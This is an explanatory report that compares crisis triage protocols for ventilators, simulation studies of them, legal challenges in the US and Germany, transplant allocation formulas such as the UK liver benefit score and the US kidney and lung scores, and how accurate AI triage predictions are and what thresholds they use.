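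The same revision introduced both deductions, although the 2020 version had already suggested some priority for people vital to the emergency response. Poorer patients and patients of colour tend to arrive sicker and with more chronic illness, so a rule based only on survival would refuse them more often. The deduction for deprived neighbourhoods is meant to offset part of this. The University of Pittsburgh used addresses partly because a deduction based on a patient's own race would face major legal and political barriers. Addresses are a rough substitute, since the deduction also goes to well-off residents of poor areas and misses poor residents of rich ones.

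The revised version still considers life-years, because it keeps the one-year rule, and the gap in points at one year has grown from 2 to 4. A patient expected to live eleven months after leaving hospital gets 4 extra points under both versions. One expected to live thirteen months used to get 2 and now gets none, though few doctors can forecast death precisely enough to distinguish these two patients.

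Age now matters less in hospitals that sort patients into groups. In 2020, these hospitals would compare everyone in the top group by age band before looking at their exact scores, so a 40-year-old with a score of 3 could go ahead of a 41-year-old with a score of 1. The 2021 scoring table uses age bands only to rank patients with identical scores.

### A policy without life-years

*Allocation of Scarce Critical Resources under Crisis Standards of Care* (2020), by the University of California Critical Care Bioethics Working Group, sets out rules for the university's six medical campuses. The aim is to save the most lives, without considering life-years or quality of life.

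| | Pittsburgh, April 2020 | Pittsburgh, April 2021 | California, June 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving the present illness | SOFA score, 1 to 4 points | Risk of death, 1 to 4 points | SOFA score, 1 to 4 points |
| Other illnesses | +2 if under five years to live, +4 if under one | +4 if under one year to live | +2 or +4 if they make death from the present illness more likely |
| Key workers | Points off or a tie-break | −1 | Exempt for three days, then −4, later −2 |
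| Deprived neighbourhood | No change | −1 | No change |
| First tie-break | Younger age band | Younger patient | Lottery |

In California, having less than five years to live adds no points unless the illness also makes the patient more likely to die in the present emergency. In practice, the California and Pittsburgh policies often agree. Both add 4 points for metastatic cancer with a year or less to live. Pittsburgh adds them because the patient is expected to die soon even after surviving the emergency, and California because such patients are less likely to survive critical illness. The policies differ more for people who may live for years with a serious condition.

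The California group also lists the illnesses that count, such as kidney failure requiring dialysis or cirrhosis above a certain severity. The Pittsburgh framework has no list because clinicians might apply one as a blanket judgment instead of assessing each patient. A list is easier to program, but it gives the same points to everyone who meets the definition, however well they are doing.

The group considered correcting for health inequalities and decided against it. Its members thought they had no public mandate to judge how unjust American society is or to decide how many points each injustice should be worth. That is a reasonable worry for an unelected committee, but leaving the scores uncorrected is also a choice that disadvantages poorer patients.

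To consider whether age should affect priority, the group compared a 20-year-old with a 20 percent chance of survival and a 55-year-old with a 50 percent chance. If survivors live to 75, the younger patient gains 11 years on average and the older one 10, although the older one is much more likely to survive. The group never settled whether priority by age was ethical, because lawyers advised that it was probably illegal discrimination. A lottery breaks ties instead, including ties over who loses a ventilator.

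The group rejected judgments of social value but still gave critical workers a large advantage. It argued mainly that these workers have instrumental value as a group over time, although it knew of no research that measured this effect. The group recognised that health workers on committees like it could benefit from the rule, and says it therefore relied on government guidance. Women at least 24 weeks pregnant also get 4 points off their score.

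The California policy reassesses patients every 72 hours, and a committee automatically reviews any decision that could take a machine away, so families do not have to appeal first. If a patient ranks too low to qualify for critical care, the triage officer also enters an order not to attempt resuscitation, because no ventilator would be available afterwards.

### Writing a rule without evidence

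The Society of Critical Care Medicine, a professional body for intensive care, tried to base Nates, Sicoutris and Jayaprakash's *Guidelines for the Allocation of Critical Care Resources to Adults* (2026) on evidence instead of expert opinion. A panel of 21 people, including doctors, nurses, ethicists and patient representatives, posed five questions and reviewed the research on each.

The panel's only recommendation, a conditional one, was to involve palliative care services early for patients at high risk of dying, to help shorten their stay. The panel rated the certainty of the evidence for this as very low. It found too little evidence to recommend for or against using a formal triage tool. It also made no recommendation on whether clinicians' judgment should take precedence over time-based priority, such as order of arrival. Nor did it make recommendations on transferring intensive care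 patients to other hospitals, housing them in designated areas elsewhere in the hospital, or having staff trained in intensive care look after them there.

The case for a written triage rule therefore currently rests more on consistency and openness than on any proof that it saves lives. This lack of proof does not show that triage tools fail, and a hospital without one still has to choose between patients, probably by order of arrival or the judgment of whoever is on duty. A company that sells software to apply the Pittsburgh score can claim that the software calculates the score correctly, but not that hospitals using the score lose fewer patients. Hospitals should also be able to change the software's thresholds, because new evidence may count against the current ones.

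Programmers would also have to make decisions that the Pittsburgh framework leaves open. The framework calls its four levels of risk quartiles, which would put a quarter of patients in each, but defines them by fixed risks of death. If most patients have a risk below 25 percent, the two definitions give very different scores. The stated range is 1 to 8, yet a low-risk essential worker from a deprived area would score −1. Programmers would also have to decide how many years make an age difference "significant". A triage officer can settle such points case by case, but programmers must settle them in advance, and the software will apply their answers to everyone.

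In *Simulating crisis triage*, Walsh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) programmed several triage protocols but could not find a workable way to code New York's exclusion of "any other" condition that causes almost immediate death, or California's category of metastatic cancer with a year or less to live. They also could not code Pittsburgh's 2021 mortality estimates, so they used SOFA scores instead.

### Testing the rules on past patients

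To compare protocols without unethically denying anyone a ventilator, researchers can take patients who all received one, work out who would have gone without under each protocol, and check which of those patients survived.

Herington, Shand and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care*, did this with 3,707 admissions to a hospital system in Rochester, New York, between April 2020 and May 2021. They repeatedly drew 20 patients at random, put them in pairs and ranked each pair. With one ventilator for every two patients, the higher-ranked patient in each pair got it, and the researchers assumed that the other died. They ran this 1,000 times for each rule. The table shows how many more lives and life-years each rule saved than a lottery, per 1,000 patients. (The charts originally published with the study were the wrong ones, and Herington, Shand and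 colleagues' *Correction* (2024) replaced them without changing these numbers.)

| Rule | Extra lives | Extra life-years |
|---|---|---|
| Youngest first, in ten-year bands | 29.1 | 3,419 |
| Colorado (SOFA, other illnesses and age) | 26.3 | 2,681 |
| SOFA score alone | 16.6 | 842 |
| New York (SOFA in three bands) | 13.1 | 409 |
| Maryland (SOFA bands and severe illness) | 8.5 | 423 |

About 363 of every 1,000 patients survived under the lottery, so even the best rule increased the number of survivors by only about 8 percent. The rules differed most when there was about one ventilator for every two patients. With nine ventilators for every ten patients, youngest first saved only 5 more lives per 1,000 than a lottery, and about 3 more than New York's rule. The ranking changes few outcomes when nearly everyone or nearly nobody gets a ventilator. Herington and colleagues suggest that in a mild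 shortage a hospital might reasonably choose a rule for its simplicity or public acceptance.

New York's rule did poorly partly because it hardly distinguished between patients. About 86 percent had SOFA scores low enough for the top priority band, so roughly three in four random pairs would have tied and gone to a lottery. Maryland's extra points for severe illness may have moved some likely survivors down the list, because patients in this group with higher scores for other illnesses were slightly more likely to survive once age and SOFA were taken into account.

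The youngest-first rule saved both the most lives and the most life-years, which suggests that hospitals may not have to choose between the two aims as often as ethicists assume. In Rochester, survival fell from 93 percent among patients under 25 to about 50 percent among the oldest, so age predicted survival fairly well. The two aims can still conflict in a choice between two patients, as they did with A and B. The simulation did not account for how long each patient needed the ventilator, and no patient had one taken away.

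Walsh, Zhu and colleagues' *Simulation of New York City's Ventilator Allocation Guideline* (2023) applied New York's rule to a New York City hospital system in spring 2020. It counted a crisis from the day when patients needed more than 250 ventilators, 95 percent of the system's normal supply. The crisis lasted 15 days and involved 674 patients. In the simulation, an average of about 164 of them lost a ventilator or never got one, and 94 percent of those 164 had one taken away.

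Of the patients who went without a ventilator in the simulation, 44.4 percent had survived in reality, compared with 34.8 percent of the new patients who would have received the withdrawn machines. The difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but there was no sign that reallocation saved lives. New York's rule requires reassessment after two days, after five, and every two days after that, and gives the lowest priority to many patients who are not improving. Half of these patients needed a ventilator for 12 days or more. A large group of those who lost their ventilators had been on them for at least a week with a moderate SOFA score, or with a low one that had stopped improving. In reality, 60.6 percent of that group had survived.

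Walsh and colleagues then changed the rule to rank the lowest-priority patients by their current SOFA scores. More people would have gone without a ventilator, about 188, but only 25.3 percent of them had actually survived. The number of likely survivors denied a ventilator therefore fell from about 73 to about 47. The researchers designed the change using the same patients they tested it on, so it would probably work less well for other patients.

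The study also shows how missing data can distort a program's priority rankings. The researchers treated any missing part of a SOFA score as normal, which is common practice, so some patients looked healthy because nobody had recorded how sick they were. Nearly a third of the patients who got top priority when they went on the ventilator were missing three or more of the score's six parts. Only 20 percent of the patients with these gaps survived, about the same share as in the lowest-priority group.

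The group's larger 2026 project compares eight strategies: New York's rule and the improved version, the Pittsburgh and California policies, protocols from Maryland and Saskatchewan, a lottery, and first come, first served. The researchers ran each strategy 10,000 times on data from 2,365 patients in the same surge. They simulated triage decisions at 10 each morning and assumed that everyone who went without a ventilator died, except in separate runs where some patients who would have survived with one also lived without it. Walsh and colleagues have so far published only the method, not whether Pittsburgh's or California's rule would have saved more of these patients.

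### SOFA scores and race

The University of Pittsburgh gave two reasons for moving away from SOFA in 2021. The score was poor at distinguishing which COVID-19 patients would die, and it overestimated the risk of death for Black patients compared with white patients. The revised framework suggests LAPS2, another measure of illness severity, which seemed to be more accurate and better calibrated for racial minorities.

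One suspected cause of the bias is the part of SOFA that measures kidney function, which uses creatinine, a waste product in the blood. Colorado changed its version of the score in 2021 to reduce the bias. Suppose a Black patient and a white patient are equally likely to survive, but a creatinine reading raises the Black patient's SOFA score from 8 to 9. Under Pittsburgh's 2020 bands, that adds a point, and the Black patient could lose the ventilator as a result.

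A better predictor would correct that kind of error, but it would not help people who are actually less likely to survive because of poverty. Pittsburgh also has the neighbourhood deduction to help them.

The simulations did not find the bias that earlier studies had reported. In Rochester, white patients had slightly higher SOFA scores on average than Black or Hispanic patients, and most of the rules gave Black and Hispanic patients somewhat more ventilators. Herington and colleagues suspect this is because poorer Black and Hispanic patients may have gone to the city's other hospital system. In the 2023 New York City study, the state's rule did not appear to widen disparities, but race was missing from the records of about a third of patients. A hospital would therefore need to check any score for bias on its own patients.

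A rule that benefits each group about equally can save fewer patients in a disadvantaged group than a rule with unequal benefits. Compared with a lottery, New York's rule saved about 16 more lives per 1,000 Black patients in Rochester, 11 more per 1,000 Hispanic patients and 14 more per 1,000 white patients. A youngest-first rule saved about 102, 144 and 4 more, largely because the Black and Hispanic patients were younger. Herington and colleagues describe the loss to white patients as marginal. Those patients might disagree, since it comes to about 9 lives per 1,000, but the gains to the other groups are far larger.

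### Legal limits on the criteria

US federal law prohibits hospitals that receive federal money from discriminating against disabled people. Disability advocates objected to triage rules that counted existing illnesses. In 2022, the civil rights office of the US health department issued updated guidance that led several states to revise their protocols. According to Walsh and colleagues, rules that count existing illnesses are most open to challenge when they are not based on an individual prediction of whether the patient will survive to leave hospital.

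By that standard, Pittsburgh's one-year rule looks vulnerable. Clinicians judge each patient individually, but the rule concerns death after discharge. California's reasoning fits the standard better, but its list of diagnoses may not count as individual assessment. A program that only looked up a patient's diagnoses and added points would have the same weakness.

The civil rights office has also issued guidance on how protocols may use age, which remains contentious. In the Rochester simulation, the youngest-first rule saved the most lives, but its legality is also the most doubtful of the rules tested.

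In Germany, guidelines from medical associations made the probability of survival the main criterion for triage, taking frailty and existing illnesses into account. Nine people with disabilities and existing conditions feared that this would always put them last for an intensive care bed, Reuters reported. The dispute went to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled in December 2021 that the legislature had violated the constitution by failing to protect disabled people from disadvantage in triage (*The legislator must take effective measures*, 2021). The court's order (2021) left lawmakers free to choose the method, as long as it protected disabled people in practice.

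Parliament responded in 2022 with section 5c of the Infection Protection Act. The law required doctors to decide solely by the probability of short-term survival and barred them from considering age, sex or disability, according to the regional news site osna.fm. It also banned withdrawing treatment from one patient to give it to another. A 2025 commentary on the German legal blog Verfassungsblog argued that this ban made the other triage rules practically irrelevant. Nearly all the rationing in the New York City simulation came from withdrawals, which suggests that order of arrival decides most cases if doctors can never take a ventilator back.

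Doctors then challenged section 5c, and on 23 September 2025 the court declared it void. The operative text, published in the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), cites Article 12 of the constitution, which protects the freedom to practise an occupation. The Library of Congress' *Germany* (2025) also reports that the rule infringed this freedom for health workers. The problem was that the federal parliament had no power to make these rules, as the regional medical chamber explained in Ärztekammer Bremen's *Ärztliche Therapiefreiheit hat einen hohen Stellenwert* (2025). The court did not find the criteria themselves unacceptable.

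Another writer on Verfassungsblog complained that the court had told the legislature it was failing in its duty, then ruled four years later that it was the wrong legislature to act. In *Triage-Entscheidung des Bundesverfassungsgerichts* (2025), Germany's federal and state disability commissioners called on the states to agree on uniform protections without delay. The duty that the court recognised in 2021 still stands, but sixteen state parliaments must now fulfil it, and each could choose different criteria.

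## What happened where a formula already ranks patients for organs?

The ventilator rules were simulated on patients' records and did not affect those patients' care. Transplant services have used formulas to rank patients for more than twenty years, so they can count how many received an organ and how many died waiting. They have also had to correct several mistakes in the formulas.

Three of these formulas, the UK's liver score, the US equation for kidney function and the US lung score, do not use machine learning. The liver and lung scores rely on Cox regression, a statistical method from 1972 that uses data from past patients to estimate how much each chosen variable raises or lowers the risk of death. The kidney equation is a short fixed formula. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call the liver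 score AI in a loose sense, because it comes from data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work out in their heads. Newer methods remain experimental. UHN's *AI for Transplant Decision-Making* describes a Toronto study in which AI agents simulated a committee choosing liver patients, but did not rank anyone on a real list.

### How the UK scores liver patients

The charity British Liver Trust describes three possible goals for a liver allocation scheme. The scheme could give each liver to the patient most likely to die soon without it (need), the patient likely to live longest after the transplant (utility), or the patient who would gain the most extra life (benefit). Most national schemes use need. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that allocates organs in the UK, set up a working group in 2013 to find the scheme with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest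 survival from the day a patient joins the list. The group recommended benefit a year later, according to the body's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

Before the new scheme began in March 2018, livers went to transplant centres by region, and each centre chose among its own patients by estimated need, as Allen, Taylor and colleagues explain in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. Now, when a liver becomes available, software calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for every compatible adult on the national list who has chronic liver disease or liver cancer. The score uses 21 facts about the patient and seven about the donor, according to *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?* The facts about the patient include age, the type of liver disease, blood tests and the size of any tumour. The patient with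 the highest score gets the first offer.

The score is a subtraction:

Benefit score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

Both figures cover only the next five years, so neither can exceed about 1,826 days. The British Liver Trust and Narayanan and colleagues both describe the score slightly inaccurately, as a difference in the chance of being alive after five years. Published scores run above 1,000, which makes sense only if they are measured in days.

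Survival without a transplant is harder to estimate than survival after one. Under the old rules the sickest patients tended to get livers, so they left the list before anyone could see how soon they would have died without one. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), a methods paper, explains that ignoring this would make waiting look safer than it is. The statisticians therefore gave extra weight to patients who resembled those who got transplants but had stayed on the list. Few people wait more than two years, so there is little data for the last three years of the five-year forecast. When the statisticians updated the models, they replaced the average survival curve with one they built from other registries and what seemed clinically realistic.

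The score does not cover every liver. Super-urgent patients come first, and separate rules favour children for some livers. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* counts 6,623 transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. About 2,400 of them, a little over a third, came from offers to patients the score had ranked first or next in line.

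### The five-year limit and younger patients

In a 2024 study, a score that measures extra life favoured older patients over younger ones, although it might be expected to favour the young. Researchers calculated the score for 1,808 patients assessed in Edinburgh, using synthetic data alongside the patients' records.

| Median | Aged 25 to 49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of liver disease (UKELD score) | 56 | 56 |
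| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The two groups were equally ill by the UK's standard severity measure, but the older patients scored almost twice as high. Some older patients could probably have got a liver while still too well to meet the minimum criteria for joining the list. Many younger patients would have had to become extremely ill to get one. Neither the US system nor Eurotransplant, which serves several European countries, ranked patients by age in this way.

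Nearly all of the gap comes from predicted survival without a transplant, which differs by 598 days between the groups, while predicted survival with a transplant differs by only 26 days. Narayanan and colleagues explain that about 85 percent of patients live at least five years after a transplant, so when counting stops at five years, almost everyone seems to survive about equally long after the operation. The score therefore mostly measures need in practice, although the scheme was meant to rank patients by benefit.

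The five-year limit also leaves out much of what younger patients stand to gain. Suppose a typical younger patient would live 30 years with a new liver and a typical older one 12 years. Given the survival without a transplant shown in the table, the transplant would add more than 27 years for the younger patient and about 11 for the older. Under the five-year limit, the older patient counts as gaining more. A rule that counted all expected life-years would reverse the ranking and give older patients reason to complain.

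Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers as saying they chose five years because data for that period were readily available. They made the choice for statistical convenience, but it has an ethical consequence, because the model ignores any time a patient survives beyond the fifth year after a transplant. An auditor could not learn this from the list of 28 inputs and would have to ask what the model predicts, and for how long.

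The limit explains only part of the problem. The models also predict that younger patients will survive more than three times as long on the waiting list as equally ill older ones. If that is right, the older patients are in greater danger and a scheme based on need should favour them. But the Edinburgh researchers suspected that biases in the waiting-list data and the short follow-up had made the predictions less accurate. Extending the limit would not correct such errors.

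### What the transplant authorities replied

In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group warned in a written response, which Narayanan and colleagues reproduce, that the five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain. The warning had no effect, and the problem got wider attention only in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis. She had learned of the score by accident. NHS staff repeatedly told her that she would not understand it, but she worked out how it affected her with an online calculator built by a surgeon and his team. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were.

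NHS Blood and Transplant replied that this was incorrect. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers because they had the highest benefit score in the country, and another 285 had received them by other routes. Those figures refute Trivedi's claim as he worded it, but they do not show whether a younger patient waits longer than an equally ill older one. *Algorithmic bias age discrimination contributing to liver transplant waiting times*, on agediscrimination.info, reports that younger patients waited an average of 156 days longer than those over 60.

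A better defence of the scheme is that fewer people seem to die soon after joining the list. *National liver offering scheme at 5 years* found that death rates one, three and six months after joining were lower in every year since the launch than in the year before it, except the worst year of COVID-19. Death rates also evened out across age groups. The advantage is less clear at one year. In the ninety-month review, 6 to 12 percent of patients, depending on the year they joined, died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, compared with 10 to 11 percent before the scheme. One-year survival after a transplant did not change significantly.

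It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the score, because the UK moved from sharing livers regionally to sharing them nationally at the same time. That change would have helped very ill patients in regions with few donor livers, whatever formula ranked them.

### A fault that favoured patients without cancer

The second fault was that some predictions made no medical sense, as Attia, Rowe and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*. Changing a patient's record from no cancer to cancer, with everything else the same, lengthened the predicted survival without a transplant. That lowered the benefit score, and patients with cancer rarely got livers through the scheme in roughly its first three years.

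The developers had fitted separate models to patients with and without cancer. Each model could look reasonable by itself, and the fault appeared only when someone ran the same invented patient through both. According to a reader's comment on the essay by Narayanan and colleagues, defenders of the score replied that patients with cancer often have more stable livers, and that the cancer may return after an early transplant. These points might justify a lower priority for some patients with cancer, but they do not explain why a tumour would make an otherwise identical patient live longer.

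The committee monitoring the scheme had already noticed that cancer patients received few offers. In November 2019, the Liver Advisory Group, which sets liver policy, agreed to investigate. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* (2021), which presents the results, reports that the investigators traced some unexpected findings to the choice of baseline year. The software had been treating every new patient without cancer as if they had joined the list in 2006, and every new patient with cancer as if they had joined in 2009. Choosing a different year could shift the predicted survival curve considerably.

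New estimates came into use in October 2022, four and a half years after the launch. Seven months later, NHS Blood and Transplant stopped the non-cancer models from counting whether a patient was already in hospital. A simple software error was fixed much faster. In September 2019, an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes introduced an untested change to the liver scheme that altered how many patients appeared by name in the ranking, and staff reversed it after eight days.

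### Appeals and the planned replacement

Doctors can turn down a liver offered to their patient on the basis of the score, and they often do. One patient received 34 offers. But according to the *Financial Times* investigation, doctors could not override the score to move a patient up, and patients could not appeal. The NHS Blood and Transplant policy mentions mechanisms for exceptional cases, and a national panel hears appeals about who may join the list. Neither seems to have helped patients who were already on the list and thought their rank was wrong.

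Some centres found a way around the national score by giving locally allocated livers to patients it disadvantages. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a statement from September 2025, calls these livers a lifeline. The charity represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, which scars the bile ducts and often begins in a person's twenties or thirties. A patient's chances then depend partly on which centre they attend and how its doctors use their discretion, which is the kind of variation a national scheme was meant to reduce.

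In a joint response, *NLOS Review* (2025), PSC Support and six other patient organisations asked NHS Blood and Transplant to count more years of life, publish a peer-reviewed account of the calculation and consider quality of life. Some patients described waiting for years with constant itching or repeated infections, unable to work. The score counts a day spent like that the same as any other day. Including quality of life would raise these patients' priority, because a transplant would relieve their suffering as well as extend their lives. It could also lower the priority of some disabled people, as quality-adjusted life-years do.

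According to PSC Support's September statement, the draft review of the scheme recommended a simpler score based on need, a calculator that patients and doctors could use, and an appeals process straight away. It also recommended that the formula no longer use age as an unadjusted variable. PSC Support agreed, but complained that changes approved more than five years earlier had never been made in the software.

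In December, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and that Ian Rowe, who co-wrote the 2023 letter about implausible results, and Lisa Mumford would lead its implementation. The policy that took effect two months earlier still ranked patients by transplant benefit. Ranking them by need instead may change the order less than it sounds, because the current score already depends mainly on survival without a transplant. Changing how the formula handles age would probably matter more to younger patients.

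### Race in the US kidney equation

In the United States, time on the waiting list is a large part of a kidney patient's priority. For an adult, this time starts to count when they begin dialysis or when their estimated kidney function falls to 20 or below, compared with around 100 in a healthy young adult. Laboratories estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product also used in the SOFA score. Equations in use from 1999 adjusted the result for race, because studies had found higher creatinine levels in people who identified as Black.

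The adjustment gave Black patients estimates about 16 to 18 percent higher, according to HCPLive's *OPTN policy gave back time to waitlisted Black kidney candidates*. If the equation put a non-Black patient at 18, it would put a Black patient of the same age, sex and creatinine level at about 21. The non-Black patient could start accumulating waiting time immediately, while the Black patient had to wait until their kidneys got worse.

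An audit of the allocation formula alone could have missed this, because the formula did not include race. The adjustment came earlier, in a laboratory result that doctors used for many other purposes. Two professional societies recommended an equation without race in 2021, 22 years after the first race-adjusted equation appeared. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets US allocation rules, banned the race adjustment in June 2022.

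The ban helped future patients but did not restore the waiting time that patients already on the list had lost. OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate*, approved that December, addressed this by backdating their waiting time. The *Implementation notice* (2023) from UNOS, which ran the network, required every kidney programme to search its own list for affected patients, notify all its patients, submit corrections and confirm by January 2024 that it had finished.

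UNOS's *Median of 1.7 years of waiting time awarded to Black kidney candidates* reports that half of the candidates whose waiting times were corrected gained at least 1.7 years. In the first six months, 506 people with corrected times received a kidney. One of them, Craig, learned of his four-year credit only a few days before his transplant, according to American Kidney Fund's *Removing race kidney tests increases Black patient transplants*.

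HealthDay's *Wait time modification policy tied to increase in kidney transplants* (2026) reports that a study in *JAMA Internal Medicine* later linked the policy to higher transplant rates among Black patients. The correction did not increase the supply of kidneys, so other patients will have waited longer. They had been ahead partly because of the error, which makes their loss easier to justify. Backdating could not help patients who had already died or become too ill for surgery.

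### The weights in the US lung score

OPTN made its priorities for lungs much more explicit. Since March 2023, it has ranked patients by a composite allocation score out of 100.

| What earns points | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Risk of dying within a year without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 when joining the list | 20 |
| Being hard to match because of blood type, antibodies or height | 15 |
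| Having donated an organ while alive | 5 |
| Ease of getting the lungs to the patient | 10 |

As the table shows, OPTN gives urgency and survival after the transplant equal weight, and it rewards past donors, as Persad and colleagues proposed. The previous score, in use since 2005, gave urgency twice the weight of survival after a transplant and used predictions only one year ahead. People chose the weights, and regression models are used to estimate survival.

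To find out how much each factor affects the ranking, a hospital has to look at how much actual patients' scores on it differ, because the maximum points do not show this. If most patients have similar expected survival after a transplant, as the UK liver patients did, those 25 points will rarely separate them.

OPTN had a problem of this kind with blood type. Patients of any blood type can receive type O lungs, but type O patients can receive no others. The old system usually offered lungs first to patients with the donor's blood type. The new one replaced that rule with points for blood type, but type O patients got too few to make up for the extra competition, and they began to receive fewer transplants.

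OPTN gave type O patients more points in September 2023, about six months after the launch. It could act quickly partly because blood type is easy to track and the fix was to change a few numbers in a published table. Doctors who think a patient's score is too low can also ask a national review board of lung transplant specialists to raise it.

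## How accurate are the predictions behind AI triage and life-support decisions?

NHS Blood and Transplant took years to correct its liver allocation score, although it had records of every patient on the waiting list. Predictions in an emergency department are harder to check. The software has only a few minutes of information about someone who might have any of hundreds of conditions, and the care that follows a prediction can change whether it comes true.

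### Ranking patients by risk

Researchers often judge a triage model by its area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that the model gave a higher risk to a randomly chosen emergency patient who later needed critical care than to a randomly chosen one who did not. A model that guessed would score 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1.

Ashour and El-Banna included 27 studies in their October 2026 review, but only four were similar enough to combine. Those four, published between 2018 and 2021, tested models that predict which adults will need critical care or deteriorate. The models had a combined AUC of 0.874, compared with 0.740 to 0.797 for conventional triage in the same studies. If each pair of patients had one who went on to need critical care or deteriorate and one who did not, the models would rank roughly ten more pairs in every hundred correctly than conventional triage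 would.

Results varied widely between the four studies, and the reviewers estimate that a model in a new setting could score between about 0.80 and 0.92. They also checked 14 studies of prediction models for bias and rated only one as low risk. The usual weakness was poor analysis and validation, which tend to make a model look better than it will be elsewhere.

Healthcare Dive reported in 2024 that a general-purpose language model picked the more acutely ill of two emergency patients in 89 percent of pairs, about as well as a physician who reviewed some of the same material.

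A model can have a high AUC and still raise many false alarms, because most people in an emergency department are not critically ill. If 500 of 10,000 patients need critical care, a model with an AUC near 0.87 might flag 80 percent of them and 20 percent of everyone else. It would find 400 critically ill patients, miss 100 and wrongly flag 1,900 others. Only about one in six flagged patients would need critical care.

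The AUC also does not measure calibration or what happens after the prediction. A better ranking saves a life only if staff act on it, a bed is available and earlier treatment makes a difference. A model can have a high AUC because it identifies patients who will die however quickly doctors treat them.

An accurate model may still predict the wrong thing for triage. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, describes a two-month study of nearly 50,000 visits at seven New York hospitals that compared a model's forecasts of who would be admitted with those of more than 500 nurses. The model forecast admissions accurately, and adding the nurses' predictions did not significantly improve it. Such forecasts help hospitals plan beds, but admission is a poor measure of urgency. Someone with a broken hip will almost certainly be admitted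 and can usually wait an hour, while someone with a severe allergic reaction needs treatment within minutes and may go home the same day.

Accuracy, the percentage of cases a model gets right, depends heavily on which cases the researchers chose. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* tested six language models on 50 written cases, half of which needed immediate emergency care, and the models were right about 89 percent of the time. A program that sent everyone to the emergency department would have scored 50 percent on that test. In a department where 5 percent of patients are critically ill, a program that never raised an alarm would be 95 percent accurate.

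### When a risk is high enough to act on

To turn a risk into a decision, somebody has to compare the harm of a missed emergency with the harm of a false alarm. Let *p* be the chance that a patient needs immediate care, *M* the cost of a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm. If staff escalate (move the patient ahead for immediate care), the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *F*, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*. If they let the patient wait, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. The two are equal when

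*p* = *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

and above that point it is better to escalate. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ (1 + 19), or 5 percent. Among patients exactly at the threshold, staff would raise 19 false alarms for each emergency they caught, which is the most that a ratio of 19 to 1 can justify.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula to AI triage. It stresses that no single ratio is correct, because a remote clinic and a crowded city hospital may reasonably choose different ones.

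The formula helps to interpret a projection by Ashour and El-Banna. They estimate that AI triage could lead to 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses per 10,000 visits but 45 to 120 more false alarms, or between about one and ten extra false alarms for each additional patient caught. A hospital that considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm would accept even ten, but one that considers it five times as bad might not. Ashour and El-Banna calculated these figures from published error rates and assumptions about how common critical illness is, not from results observed in hospitals.

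A false alarm does fairly little harm to the patient who gets it, perhaps some unnecessary tests. Most of the harm falls on other people in the queue, who wait longer for a doctor and a bed. Suppose one false alarm delays four people, each with a 1 percent chance of being an emergency that triage has missed. On average it delays 0.04 emergencies. If delaying an emergency is as harmful as missing one, a miss is 25 times as harmful as a false alarm, and the threshold for raising an alarm is about 4 percent. In a crowded department where a false alarm delays ten such people, a miss is 10 times as harmful and the threshold rises to about 9 percent.

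So part of the ratio depends on the queue, which a hospital could measure, and a threshold that suits a quiet night may be wrong for a busy one. Raising the threshold when the department is full also means that the same patient gets less urgent care because of crowding. A hospital that does this should record the estimated risk separately from the triage level. Otherwise the shortage will not show in its records, as happens when nurses assign levels according to free beds.

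The formula also applies to one patient at a time. If two people have risks of 6 and 12 percent and the threshold is 5 percent, both should be admitted immediately. If only one bed is free, the hospital needs a priority rule to choose between them.

### Results from working emergency departments

*AI-Based Triage Decision Support* includes results from three US emergency departments that began using its tool between May 2021 and April 2023. The researchers compared 170,723 visits from the 180 days before and the 180 days after each site began using it. Afterwards, nurses put 35.4 percent of patients in the two least urgent levels, up from 23.9 percent, and the share in the middle level fell from 48.8 to 39.7 percent. The median stay fell from 311 minutes to 292, and the researchers attribute about 16 of those 19 minutes to the tool. The departments also handled 9.6 percent more visits.

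About 22,700 patients were in the two most urgent levels in both periods, although the departments were busier in the second. The main change was therefore that more patients went into the less urgent levels. Moving patients to those levels shortens the queue for everyone else if the patients moved can safely use a fast-track area. But the median stay would also be shorter if a few seriously ill people had gone to the fast track by mistake. To judge safety, a hospital needs to know how many patients in the less urgent levels later needed intensive care or emergency surgery.

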